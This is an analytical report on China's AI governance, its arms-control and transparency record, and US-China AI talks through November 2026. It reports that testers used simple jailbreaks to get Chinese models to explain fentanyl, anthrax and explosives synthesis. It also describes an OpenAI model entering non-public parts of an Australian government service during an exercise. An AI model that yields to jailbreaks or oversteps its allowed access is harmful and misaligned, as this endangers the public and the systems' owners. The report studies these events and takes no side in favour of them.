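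The third edition of TC260's framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), appeared on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the annual cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Its preface says that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. A new nine-page appendix covers managing the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The framework also calls innovation in AI the "first priority".

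### Five commitments and their domestic counterparts

| China's advice abroad | Main counterpart at home | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AI under human control | Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Mostly guidance, with mandatory standards planned for high-risk sectors |
| Test AI according to its risks | Security assessment before public launch; grading scheme in the Framework | Assessment binding, grading voluntary |
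| Prepare for emergencies | Guidelines on AI emergency response, September 2025 | Voluntary |
| Share AI openly | Companies may publish their best models | Ministries have proposed export licences for the largest |
| Make AI fair | Ban on discrimination in the 2023 measures | Binding |

China has made the most progress on human control in its guidelines for AI agents. As Geopolitechs explains, these divide decisions into those only people may make, those people may delegate and those an agent may make alone. Users keep the final say throughout. In an interview translated by Sinocism, an official of the internet regulator listed "behavioral loss-of-control" among the risks. High-risk sectors such as healthcare will face mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. The guidelines also set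 a target of 70% adoption of such systems across major industries by 2027.

Giving users the final say protects them well against an agent that spends their money without asking, but it does little to stop a user who wants the agent to do harm or a system that hides what it is doing. Some Chinese experts consider that last danger remote. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over highly advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the problem unlikely in the near term.

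China's mandatory AI risk testing mostly covers content, while testing for catastrophic dangers is mostly voluntary. Chinese standards allow developers to hire outside assessors but do not require it, according to The Straits Times. Emergency response is at an earlier stage. The 2025 guidelines set out procedures and responsibilities for AI incidents, but AI Safety in China found that they mentioned the risks of frontier AI only briefly.

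China comes closest to following its own advice on the open release of AI models. The government lets companies give their models away, and its proposed export controls would keep open release fairly easy. China is much less open about test results, as the published tests of Chinese models show.

China's record is hardest to defend on fairness. China opposed discrimination based on ethnicity or belief in its 2023 Initiative, and its generative AI measures forbid it. Yet under the sample test questions, an ordinary request about Uyghur culture would count as a threat to national unity.

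China also asks other countries not to discriminate against its companies. But in early 2023, Chinese authorities told Tencent and Ant Group to keep ChatGPT off their platforms, and Apple later had to remove about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store, as Zhang records. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in China anyway, so there were barriers on both sides, but China's own restrictions weaken its objections when other countries exclude Chinese chatbots.

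### What Chinese developers do

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu, signed a pledge to test their models for safety. China Media Project notes that ten of them also contributed to the standard that puts socialist values first, and concludes that "safety" in the pledge probably meant much the same thing as in the standard. That doesn't follow, because companies have to obey the content rules whatever else they worry about, and so have good reason to help write them.

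In July 2025 the industry ministry's China Academy of Information and Communications Technology published ratings of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the academy rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium. The other two presumably did worse, since ChinAI says the academy's tests found some high risks. Test results are more useful than pledges, but the academy reports most of its results without naming the models, so customers cannot tell which to avoid.

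The academy's interest in extreme dangers has fluctuated. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, checked models for an "appeal for power" and an "inclination for anti-humanity". A year later it published results only on hallucination, or stating false things as fact, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. In February 2026 it released a much broader version that includes frontier risks. This fits Singer and Sheehan's view that China's attention to AI safety moves in cycles.

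Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organization, runs a separate platform that tests Chinese and foreign models. Headlines in its *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, and in August that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. The trends cover foreign models too, so they are not evidence that Chinese developers are more careless than American ones.

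Moonshot is the clearest case of a Chinese company limiting a dangerous ability in its own model. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal offset about a sixth of the gain the new model would otherwise have made.

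The new model was therefore still far better at hacking than the old one. Its weights are also open, so a skilled user could train some of the missing material back in. Even so, Moonshot accepted a lower score on a test that some customers care about, which is better evidence of concern than signing a pledge.

Moonshot's decision to curb hacking ability in its new Kimi model is limited evidence about the government. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to growing fears of AI-powered hacking. China proposed banning exports of technology for generating malicious code a week before the release, too late to affect the training data, though Moonshot may have known what officials were planning.

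One careful company also cannot do much alone. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from CNAS, a Washington think tank that considers Chinese AI a serious threat, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable models. The state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control fairly low also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

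### Growth first, with limits

Chinese leaders may still be sincere about catastrophic risk. A government can put growth first and also want protection from the few disasters that would end that growth. China built high-speed railways very quickly, but after a crash near Wenzhou killed 40 people in 2011, it cut train speeds and suspended approval of new lines. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because the limits came after the accident, and some AI accidents might leave no chance to correct the mistake.

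American policy has similar gaps. Ten months after the United States led the UN's first resolution on AI, President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. China has also moved ahead of the United States in regulating AI companions. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that is very critical of Beijing, warns that the United States lacks a national security framework for them, although FDD doesn't want Washington to copy China's rules.

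Britain, the host of the Bletchley summit, also has gaps in its AI rules. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November 2026 by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten. The missing measures include mandatory incident reporting, controls on models that companies use internally, and a power to stop dangerous systems. China's regulator already has part of that last power, since it can block a public launch.

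These comparisons make it unreasonable to treat every gap in Chinese law as proof of bad faith. But British legislators published their list of failings, and Chinese legislators are unlikely to do the same, so foreigners have to judge China's system largely from its rules and a few anonymous test results.

The promised AI law could show much more clearly whether China will adopt at home the safeguards it recommends abroad. If the law required developers to test their most capable models for loss of control, including models they use only internally, China would be accepting a burden that it has so far mostly recommended to others. If the law mainly made data and computing power easier to get, it would help Chinese companies and leave the Framework's warnings as advice.

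## China's record on arms control and transparency

Long before other governments raised AI with China, they were asking it to accept limits on its weapons and to prove that it kept to them. Some wanted only a signed declaration, while others wanted China to keep supplying information, known as notification, or to admit foreign inspectors. China's responses are a useful guide to how it would treat an AI agreement. Its record on inspections is better than its critics tend to acknowledge, though it has been less open with information than its officials claim.

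### A ban with five conditions

On 13 April 2018 China's delegation told a UN expert group in Geneva that it wanted to negotiate a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons. The delegates stressed that the ban should cover only the use of these weapons, which would leave every country free to develop and build them. The same day, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms, according to CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018).

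A position paper that China had released a few days earlier did not support a ban, as Lawfare pointed out, and it defined such weapons very narrowly. The definition returned in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which suggests a treaty against weapons that meet all five of these conditions:

| Condition | Meaning | A weapon that escapes the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | A drone that only finds targets for other weapons |
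| Autonomy | No human intervenes or has control during the entire task | A drone that a pilot steers to the battlefield before it picks its own targets |
| No termination | Once it starts, nobody can stop it | A drone with a recall command |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | A drone that attacks only people in a certain uniform |
| Evolution | It learns by itself and gains abilities beyond what humans expected | A drone whose software never changes in use |

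China's ban would not cover armed drones that an army released over a town to kill anyone carrying a rifle, even if no person approved any of the killings. The drones would be lethal and autonomous, but they would fail the other three of the ban's five conditions if an officer could recall them, they distinguished between people, and their software stayed the same. Most supporters of a treaty want to prohibit weapons that work without meaningful human control or that target people, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), so they would object to these drones on both grounds.

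A weapon that met all five conditions would kill at random, ignore its owner's orders and change in ways its owner had not foreseen. No army would want one, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. The ban might become narrower still, because China writes that the characteristics are "not limited to" these five, and a weapon would also have to meet any that negotiators added.

China argues for a narrow definition of autonomous weapons on the grounds that a general ban could weaken countries' legitimate defences, and that autonomy does no humanitarian harm in, say, a reconnaissance drone. That is a good reason to limit the definition to lethal weapons, but not to exempt every weapon that can be switched off.

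The paper also proposes rules for "acceptable" autonomous weapons. These weapons must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. The rules sound much stricter, but each country would decide how to carry them out. China does not explain what should happen to a weapon that is not under human control but fails one of the five conditions.

### Votes and summits

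The UN General Assembly first voted on autonomous weapons in 2023. It has since voted on military AI more broadly and on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. These resolutions are not binding, and neither are the documents from three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain hosted.

| Text | Result | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
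| Autonomous weapons, November 2023 (committee) | 164 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | Abstained | For |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166 for, 3 against, 15 abstaining | Abstained | For |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining | Abstained | Against |
| Military AI, November 2024 (committee) | 165 for, 2 against, 6 abstaining | Neither against nor abstaining | For |
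| Military AI, December 2025 | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining | Neither against nor abstaining | Against |
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118 for, 9 against, 44 abstaining | Abstained | Against |
| REAIM summit, The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| REAIM summit, Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 endorsed | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| REAIM summit, A Coruña, 2026 | 45 endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

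The 2023 positions come from Computer Weekly, which cites the UN's meeting report, and from *Large majority against killer robots* (2023). For 2024, UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) records the totals, and Human Rights Watch lists the abstainers, who included Ukraine, Poland and the Baltic states, so a country could abstain out of fear of a dangerous neighbour. United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents and abstainers of 2025. China was not among them for military AI, or among those listed in United Nations coverage of the 2024 committee vote, so it either voted for those resolutions or did not vote.

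*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution on nuclear command or abstained. China was not among the nine opponents, so it must have abstained.

China's voting barely changed in these years, but the American position shifted so much that by 2025 China was the more cooperative of the two in these votes. That year the United States opposed all three resolutions. It objected that the one on military AI might start the world down an "unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

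China became less willing to sign declarations at the summits on military AI. Both China and the United States endorsed the 2023 statement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. The United States also endorsed the Seoul "blueprint for action", but China did not, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report in Dawn. Neither country signed at A Coruña in February 2026. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, counted 40 endorsements soon afterwards, and the official list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later reached 45.

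The contents of these documents don't fully explain why China did not endorse them. The A Coruña text, REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), stresses capacity-building, one of China's favourite causes. It asks countries to share information about their national oversight only where this is consistent with national security. The Seoul plan was one of the few state-led initiatives to directly address AI in nuclear forces, according to *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025), a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Two months after China declined to endorse the plan, Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control nuclear weapons. China may prefer to make such statements with the United States as an equal rather than sign a text that American allies drafted.

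Talks on a treaty have also moved slowly. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In November, a review conference extended the talks to 2028 without committing to binding rules. Activists accused military powers such as Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The talks work by consensus, so one country's objection is enough to block an agreement. If the Chinese government had wanted no treaty, it could have kept quiet and let Russia object.

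### Nuclear promises and nuclear numbers

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. The State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (November 2025) repeats the promise and calls it "the most practical measure of transparency".

The United States has always refused to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, so China's promise is more than a formality. But nobody can verify a promise about a future war, and a country with far fewer weapons than its rival gives up little by renouncing a first strike that it would probably regret. The white paper also says that China is improving its early warning and rapid response. These improvements could let it launch its missiles before incoming ones land, which would not break the promise as long as the warning was correct.

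China was among the first to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, in September 1996, but has not ratified it. The United States also signed, but its Senate voted against ratification in 1999. The treaty cannot take effect unless both countries ratify it, so neither has to accept its on-site inspections. China hosts monitoring stations, and the treaty's organization has certified six of them since December 2016. In February 2026, American officials accused China of a secret nuclear test in 2020, but the organization said its network had detected no such test.

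China has been much less willing to discuss the size of its arsenal. When the first Trump administration invited it to join nuclear talks with Russia, China refused, on the grounds that it had about 300 warheads and the other two had around 6,000 each. A Chinese official said in 2020 that China would gladly take part if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. By early 2025, outside estimates put China's arsenal at about 600 warheads, twice as many as before but still far fewer than either of the other two had. In the white paper, China argues that the countries with the largest arsenals should make deep cuts first and that the others should join talks "when conditions are ripe".

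American and Chinese officials held a round of arms control consultations in November 2023. China suspended the consultations in July 2024 because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. China could suspend talks on AI for the same reason, since American arms sales to Taiwan are likely to continue.

Four months later, Xi reached an agreement with Biden that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An American official had publicly invited China and Russia to make such a pledge that May, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. China made the pledge while refusing the talks in which officials might have worked out how to verify it. The United States has not shown how anyone could verify its own commitment either. SIPRI (2026) relied partly on technical journals and media reports to compare AI in the Chinese, Indian and American nuclear systems,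 because official policy was unclear in all three countries.

The UN resolution of December 2025 on nuclear command went further than the two presidents had, calling for human control and oversight of the whole system for commanding and communicating with nuclear forces. China abstained and the United States voted against it, which suggests that both governments preferred their own narrower statement.

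China's white paper on arms control was its first official statement on nuclear policy since its rapid build-up became public, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the "new era"*. In it, China says it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum its security requires, but does not say how many warheads that is. The United States, by comparison, published the size of its stockpile, 3,748 warheads, in 2024. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, a commentary for the Union of Concerned Scientists, replies to disappointed readers that more detail was never likely and would not necessarily have been good.

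### Launches, a virus and the telephone

China tells other countries about some of its military activity. It has reported its military spending to the UN every year since 2007. It has an agreement with Russia to notify each other of missile launches, and in September 2024 it gave several countries notice before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. However, it has not joined the Hague Code of Conduct, under which more than 140 countries promise to announce such launches. It also stopped reporting its civilian plutonium stocks to the International Atomic Energy Agency after its report for 2016, shortly before its nuclear arsenal began to grow quickly. Both suggest that China prefers to decide case by case whether to inform others.

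COVID-19 is the most troubling case for anyone hoping that China would report AI accidents. The white paper credits China with sharing the complete genome of the virus, but a Chinese scientist, Zhang Yongzhen, released it through an Australian colleague on 11 January 2020 without official permission. The authorities closed his laboratory the next day. When a World Health Organization (WHO) team visited Wuhan in early 2021, it asked for the individual records of 174 early patients and got only summaries. In July 2021 China rejected the WHO's plan for further work, which included audits of laboratories.

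In June 2025 the WHO's expert group on the origins of Covid-19 said that China had still not supplied hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details about animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information on safety at the city's laboratories. Other countries needed this data urgently, and China withheld it for years. Withholding it does not prove that the virus came from a laboratory. Officials may have been hiding the wildlife trade or their own slow response, or they may have resented the accusation.

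China's military has also left American calls unanswered. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, American diplomats struggled to reach anyone in authority. The two defence ministries set up a telephone link in 2008. China cut several military channels after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. In February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China agreed to restore those channels only in November 2023.

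This has some logic, because if a hotline makes American surveillance flights near China safer, the United States may fly more of them. The white paper makes a similar point when it condemns countries that call for risk reduction while creating crises. Chinese officers may also lack the authority to speak until the party's leaders have decided what to say. Both reasons would apply less strongly to an AI accident unrelated to either country's military, but waiting for the leaders to decide could still delay a warning through the planned AI incident channel.

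### Seven hundred chemical inspections

China's record is most favourable on chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans them and lets international inspectors visit factories that could make them. China has received more of these inspections than any other country. By the end of 2024 it had received 701, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, according to China's State Council Information Office.

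China's total of 701 inspections partly reflects the size of its chemical industry, since it also has the most declared sites. The inspections mostly follow from one decision in the 1990s to join the treaty, so they are not separate signs of goodwill. But China has kept to the treaty for nearly three decades, which is good evidence that the party can tolerate foreign inspectors in Chinese factories.

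China had unusually good reasons to accept the Chemical Weapons Convention. Countries outside the treaty cannot buy some important chemicals from its members. The treaty also obliges Japan to pay for destroying the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China, which have injured or killed more than 2,000 people since the Second World War. Routine inspections cover only sites that a country has declared. Members can request surprise inspections elsewhere, but none ever has.

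### What China accepts and what it refuses

| Type of request | Case | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | No first use of nuclear weapons | Promised since 1964 | Refuses |
| Declaration | Human control over nuclear use, 2024 | Agreed | Agreed |
| Notification | Missile launches | Agreement with Russia, otherwise case by case | Agreement with Russia and the Hague Code |
| Notification | Number of nuclear warheads | Never published | Published in 2024 |
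| Notification | Early COVID-19 cases | Withheld much of the data | No comparable request |
| Inspection | Chemical industry | Accepts | Accepts, but the president may refuse a visit |
| Inspection | Nuclear forces | Refuses to negotiate | Admitted Russian inspectors until 2020 |
| Inspection | Biological facilities | Supports a treaty with verification, but refused the WHO's plan | Rejected a draft treaty in 2001 |

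China has signed declarations on nuclear weapons while refusing inspections, but it has accepted inspections on chemical weapons and did not sign the declarations at the last two military AI summits. Its choices seem to depend more on what outsiders would learn than on whether an agreement involves inspections. It has accepted scrutiny of civilian factories under rules that also apply to the United States, and refused scrutiny that might reveal a military weakness or an official mistake.

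This pattern rests on only a few cases, and another could fit them almost as well. The timing is also discouraging, because China joined the chemical treaty and signed the test ban under Jiang Zemin, while Xi has accepted no inspections nearly as intrusive. But governments have negotiated very few new inspection treaties in Xi's time, so he has had little chance to accept one.

The United States has accepted much more demanding inspections than China, including up to 18 Russian visits a year to its nuclear bases, but it has also withdrawn from treaties on missile defence in 2002, intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and observation flights in 2020. China rarely leaves a treaty, partly because it has joined so few that limit its main weapons. Americans would have reason to worry that China had promised too little in an AI agreement, and Chinese officials would have reason to worry that the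 next US president would withdraw from it.

### Secrecy and the weaker side

Chinese officials and strategists have long argued that openness harms the weaker side. The white paper makes a softer version of this argument, that transparency must be voluntary and take account of each country's security.

The argument is sound for a small nuclear force. Suppose a country hides 20 missiles among 200 sites, and its enemy has 100 warheads that can each destroy one site. If the enemy doesn't know which sites hold missiles, it will destroy about ten, leaving about ten to strike back. If it does know, it can destroy all 20 with only 20 warheads. Secrecy about locations may therefore deter an attack.

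The argument is less convincing as a reason to hide the total, since an enemy that knows there are 20 missiles still doesn't know where they are. The number does help the enemy decide how many interceptors to build, but an enemy that has to guess may overestimate and build more than it would if it knew the number. The argument also weakens as China's arsenal grows.

How much secrecy about AI protects China depends on what it would have to reveal. Secrecy protects very little in an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, which foreigners can already test freely. Military AI systems are closer to nuclear weapons in this respect, as are unrepaired flaws in a model that runs a power grid, since an enemy could exploit those flaws.

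Chips may be the hardest subject. If inspectors counted the advanced chips in Chinese data centres, American officials could learn which export controls were being evaded and tighten them. China, as the weaker side in chips, would have a serious reason to refuse a count even if it intended to keep every safety promise.

The country that leads in AI has more to hide about its training methods. Chinese inspectors in an American laboratory might learn techniques that Chinese companies lack, while American inspectors in China would probably learn less. The United States rejected the draft treaty on inspecting biological facilities in 2001, arguing that visits would endanger its national security and its companies' trade secrets. American AI companies would very likely make the same objection.

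The argument does not justify China hiding an accident. A laboratory that had lost control of a model could warn other countries about the model's behaviour without disclosing the laboratory's chips or methods. The officials responsible would still be embarrassed, as officials in Wuhan were, and whether they reported the accident early would depend on whether Beijing protected them or punished them for speaking.

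## Whether self-interested motives make engagement worthless

Some critics would refuse China's AI proposals whatever they contained. They argue that China makes the proposals to serve its own interests, so governments that accept them are helping a rival, and China will break its promises once keeping them is no longer useful.

China's motives are probably self-interested, but so are the motives behind almost every agreement between states. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to prevent collisions because each wanted to protect its own ships. The agreement outlasted the Soviet Union, although neither side had trusted the other.

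An agreement that serves China harms other countries only where China gains at their expense. This is often true of market share, since a ministry that buys Chinese cloud services usually doesn't buy American ones too. It is much less true of accident prevention, which Chinese leaders have selfish reasons to want.

The prediction that China will break its promises is more serious, but it depends on whether other governments would notice and what China would lose if they did.

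### When a selfish government keeps its word

Suppose a government that cares only about prestige promises to test its most capable models for a dangerous ability before release. Using invented numbers, say it gains 6 points of prestige as long as others believe it is keeping the promise. It loses 4 points if it does the testing, because its companies lose time. If others catch it cheating, it gains no prestige and loses 5 points from the embarrassment.

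Keeping the promise is worth 6 − 4 = 2 points. If the chance of getting caught is p, cheating is worth

6 × (1 − p) − 5 × p = 6 − 11p

With no outside checks, the chance that the government is caught cheating might be 10%. Cheating is then worth 4.9 points on average, compared with 2 for keeping its promise, so the government cheats. If foreign testers raise the chance to 80%, cheating is worth −2.8 points and the government keeps its promise. It switches from cheating to keeping its promise once that chance passes 4/11, or about 36%.

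A government that also fears the danger might value its own tests at another 5 points:

| Government's motive | Keeps the promise | Cheats, 10% chance of getting caught | Cheats, 80% chance of getting caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige only | 2 | 4.9 | −2.8 |
| Prestige and safety | 7 | 4.9 | −2.8 |

A sincere government and a self-interested one behave differently only when cheating is hard to detect. If outsiders can check compliance, both keep their promises, and a foreign negotiator doesn't need to know which kind of government they are dealing with. China's long compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for inspections, is consistent with this.

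Inspections can make a promise reliable when keeping it takes little sacrifice, but they can't make a government accept a promise that would set it back too far. Suppose a rival is about to overtake the prestige-seeking government, so that testing now lowers its payoff by 10 points. Keeping the promise is then worth −4 points, cheating under inspection −2.8, and making no promise 0, so the government would refuse to sign, or withdraw if it had already signed.

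Some AI promises are much easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone can test an open-weight model, so a promise about how it behaves is easy to check. A promise about a model that a company uses only internally is much harder to check. A promise to report accidents falls in between, because a government can hide an accident inside its own laboratory but can't easily hide one that damages another country's computers.

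### What engagement costs

A better argument for refusal is that China gains from negotiating itself, even if the agreement is sound. When a respected government joins a Chinese organization, Chinese officials can cite its membership as approval of everything else the organization does. How much China gains depends on the form of engagement. A democracy that signed the WAICO agreement would lend China far more legitimacy than one that sent two engineers to compare test methods.

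Engagement can also leak technology. Testers who explain how they got a model to reveal its hacking skills may teach the other side how to build those skills. Asia Times reported in July 2026 that intellectual property protection and the risks of frontier AI would be near the top of the agenda for the American and Chinese leaders. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. That would reduce the leakage, but each side would also learn less.

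The United States could also lose time by engaging. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), a Washington think tank's analysis of the May summit, judged that Beijing wanted to extend the trade truce, gain time and head off new American tariffs and export controls. If so, China did not get everything it wanted from the AI talks. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. But outsiders can't tell whether American officials had shelved other controls to protect the talks.

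Finally, engagement can divide partners. The State Department's draft letter on choosing sides suggests that an American ally joining WAICO could expect trouble with Washington. The ally might still think membership worthwhile, but it should consider that trouble when deciding whether to join.

### What refusal costs

A government that stays out of WAICO has no vote on its rules. WAICO is new, so early members can influence its staffing, its procedures and what it teaches. Its decisions won't bind outsiders, so the United States would lose little by staying out. The loss could be larger for a country that sells AI services to WAICO's members. If those members adopted a common safety test, that country's companies might have to pass it without having had any part in writing it.

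The greater danger is having nobody to call in a crisis. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack.

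If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, Chinese security officials would have seen an intrusion by an American company's software and would have had to decide whether Washington had ordered it. An early warning from the US government might have helped, if they believed it. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries still have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and no shared understanding of how to respond, so either could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

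This risk doesn't depend on China's motives, because a government that wanted only prestige would be just as likely to misread the intrusion as one sincerely worried about AI.

### The dispute over joining WAICO

In late 2025, Nature published an opinion article titled *China is leading the world in AI governance*. It argued that China's commitment to regulating AI makes it well suited to lead international AI governance, and that other governments should "get on board" with WAICO, which was then only a proposal.

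Alex Colville replied the following week for China Media Project that China's many rules had not made its models safe. Using simple jailbreaks, he and his colleagues got DeepSeek-R1 to explain how to make fentanyl, anthrax and explosives. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gave similar answers to a trick used on ChatGPT three years earlier. OpenAI had since fixed the problem, and it closed the testers' accounts after a single such prompt. DeepSeek reported in its own technical papers that its model's jailbreak rate was up to three times that of comparable models.

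Colville also quoted an expert commentary, published with China's AI safety framework, that said the framework would "gain international trust" and lay the foundation for Chinese AI to expand abroad. He concluded that other countries should expect "China first, not safety first" whenever the two conflict.

His tests are a good answer to the claim that heavy regulation qualifies China to lead, but a poor reason to avoid talking to China, because dangerous Chinese models that anyone can download are a problem for every country. The commentary he quotes shows that China has a commercial motive, but a company that needs foreign customers' trust has good reason to make its models safer if those customers test them. Without such testing, the company can advertise safety without providing much.

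Colville was also too confident that China's commitment to open source made a reversal impossible. Less than a year later, Chinese ministries proposed export licences for the largest models, although they kept open release fairly easy.

The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. Colville accepts that China must be "at the table" but objects to letting it lead. The Nature article would have been stronger if it had said what governments should ask of China before joining, because China wants members and a government has the most bargaining power before it signs.

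### Where American and Chinese concerns overlap

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for shared interests in what the two countries tell their own people. It draws on 44 documents collected in April 2024, including laws, technical standards, company white papers and papers that accompanied new models. It leaves out international declarations because those are aimed at foreign audiences.

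Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and marked each passage that mentioned a type of risk or a way of governing AI. Two of them then independently graded the overlap on each subject. "Strong" meant the countries consistently agreed, "moderate" that they agreed in part, and "weak" that they differed fundamentally. The graders discussed any disagreements until they reached a consensus.

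The paper found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Documents from both countries included concerns about unreliable systems and about how little users know of the AI they are using, as well as support for involving many kinds of organization in governance.

This is useful evidence that American and Chinese officials could have a sensible conversation. But the grades don't measure whether the countries need each other's help. China can make its companies tell users more about their models without consulting Washington.

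The study's American evidence is also limited, since it relied heavily on President Biden's now-revoked executive order and on documents from only three companies. The study did not measure how consistently different coders would mark the same passage, so another team might grade some subjects differently.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and no second round followed. The two presidents reached the nuclear agreement themselves that November.

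Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* records that Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. They signed nothing on AI there, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described plans for talks on frontier models before Xi's visit to Washington.

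Those talks took place, but as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the consultations candid and constructive, but diplomats usually describe talks that way, so the description gives little information about the results.

Xi's visit produced more. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), published on 25 September, announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. China confirmed both the next day. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

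Their accounts of the next step differ slightly. The White House promised another exchange "by November", while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) said a "next round" would take place in November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the American phrase to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. That meeting would fit the American wording, but a "round" sounds more like a session for officials. No such session is known to have taken place by the end of November.

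Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump rejected global rules and warned that regulation could hold back innovation. According to the Chinese account reproduced in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence", in the same sentence as farm products and energy. The account records an agreement to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, but no agreement on AI.

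Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He then described the agreement more narrowly and said that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. Under the narrower version, a drone could still choose an individual target by itself. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

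BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader result, but the phrase "minimum guardrails" appears in neither the Chinese account nor Bessent's remarks. It also said the leaders had agreed to maintain the trade truce, whereas Reuters wrote that a decision on the truce would probably wait until their December meeting. The claim about guardrails therefore needs better support.

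| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Known result by the end of November |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Agreed | Agreed | One session in September, no separate November round |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed | No public staffing, threshold or procedure |
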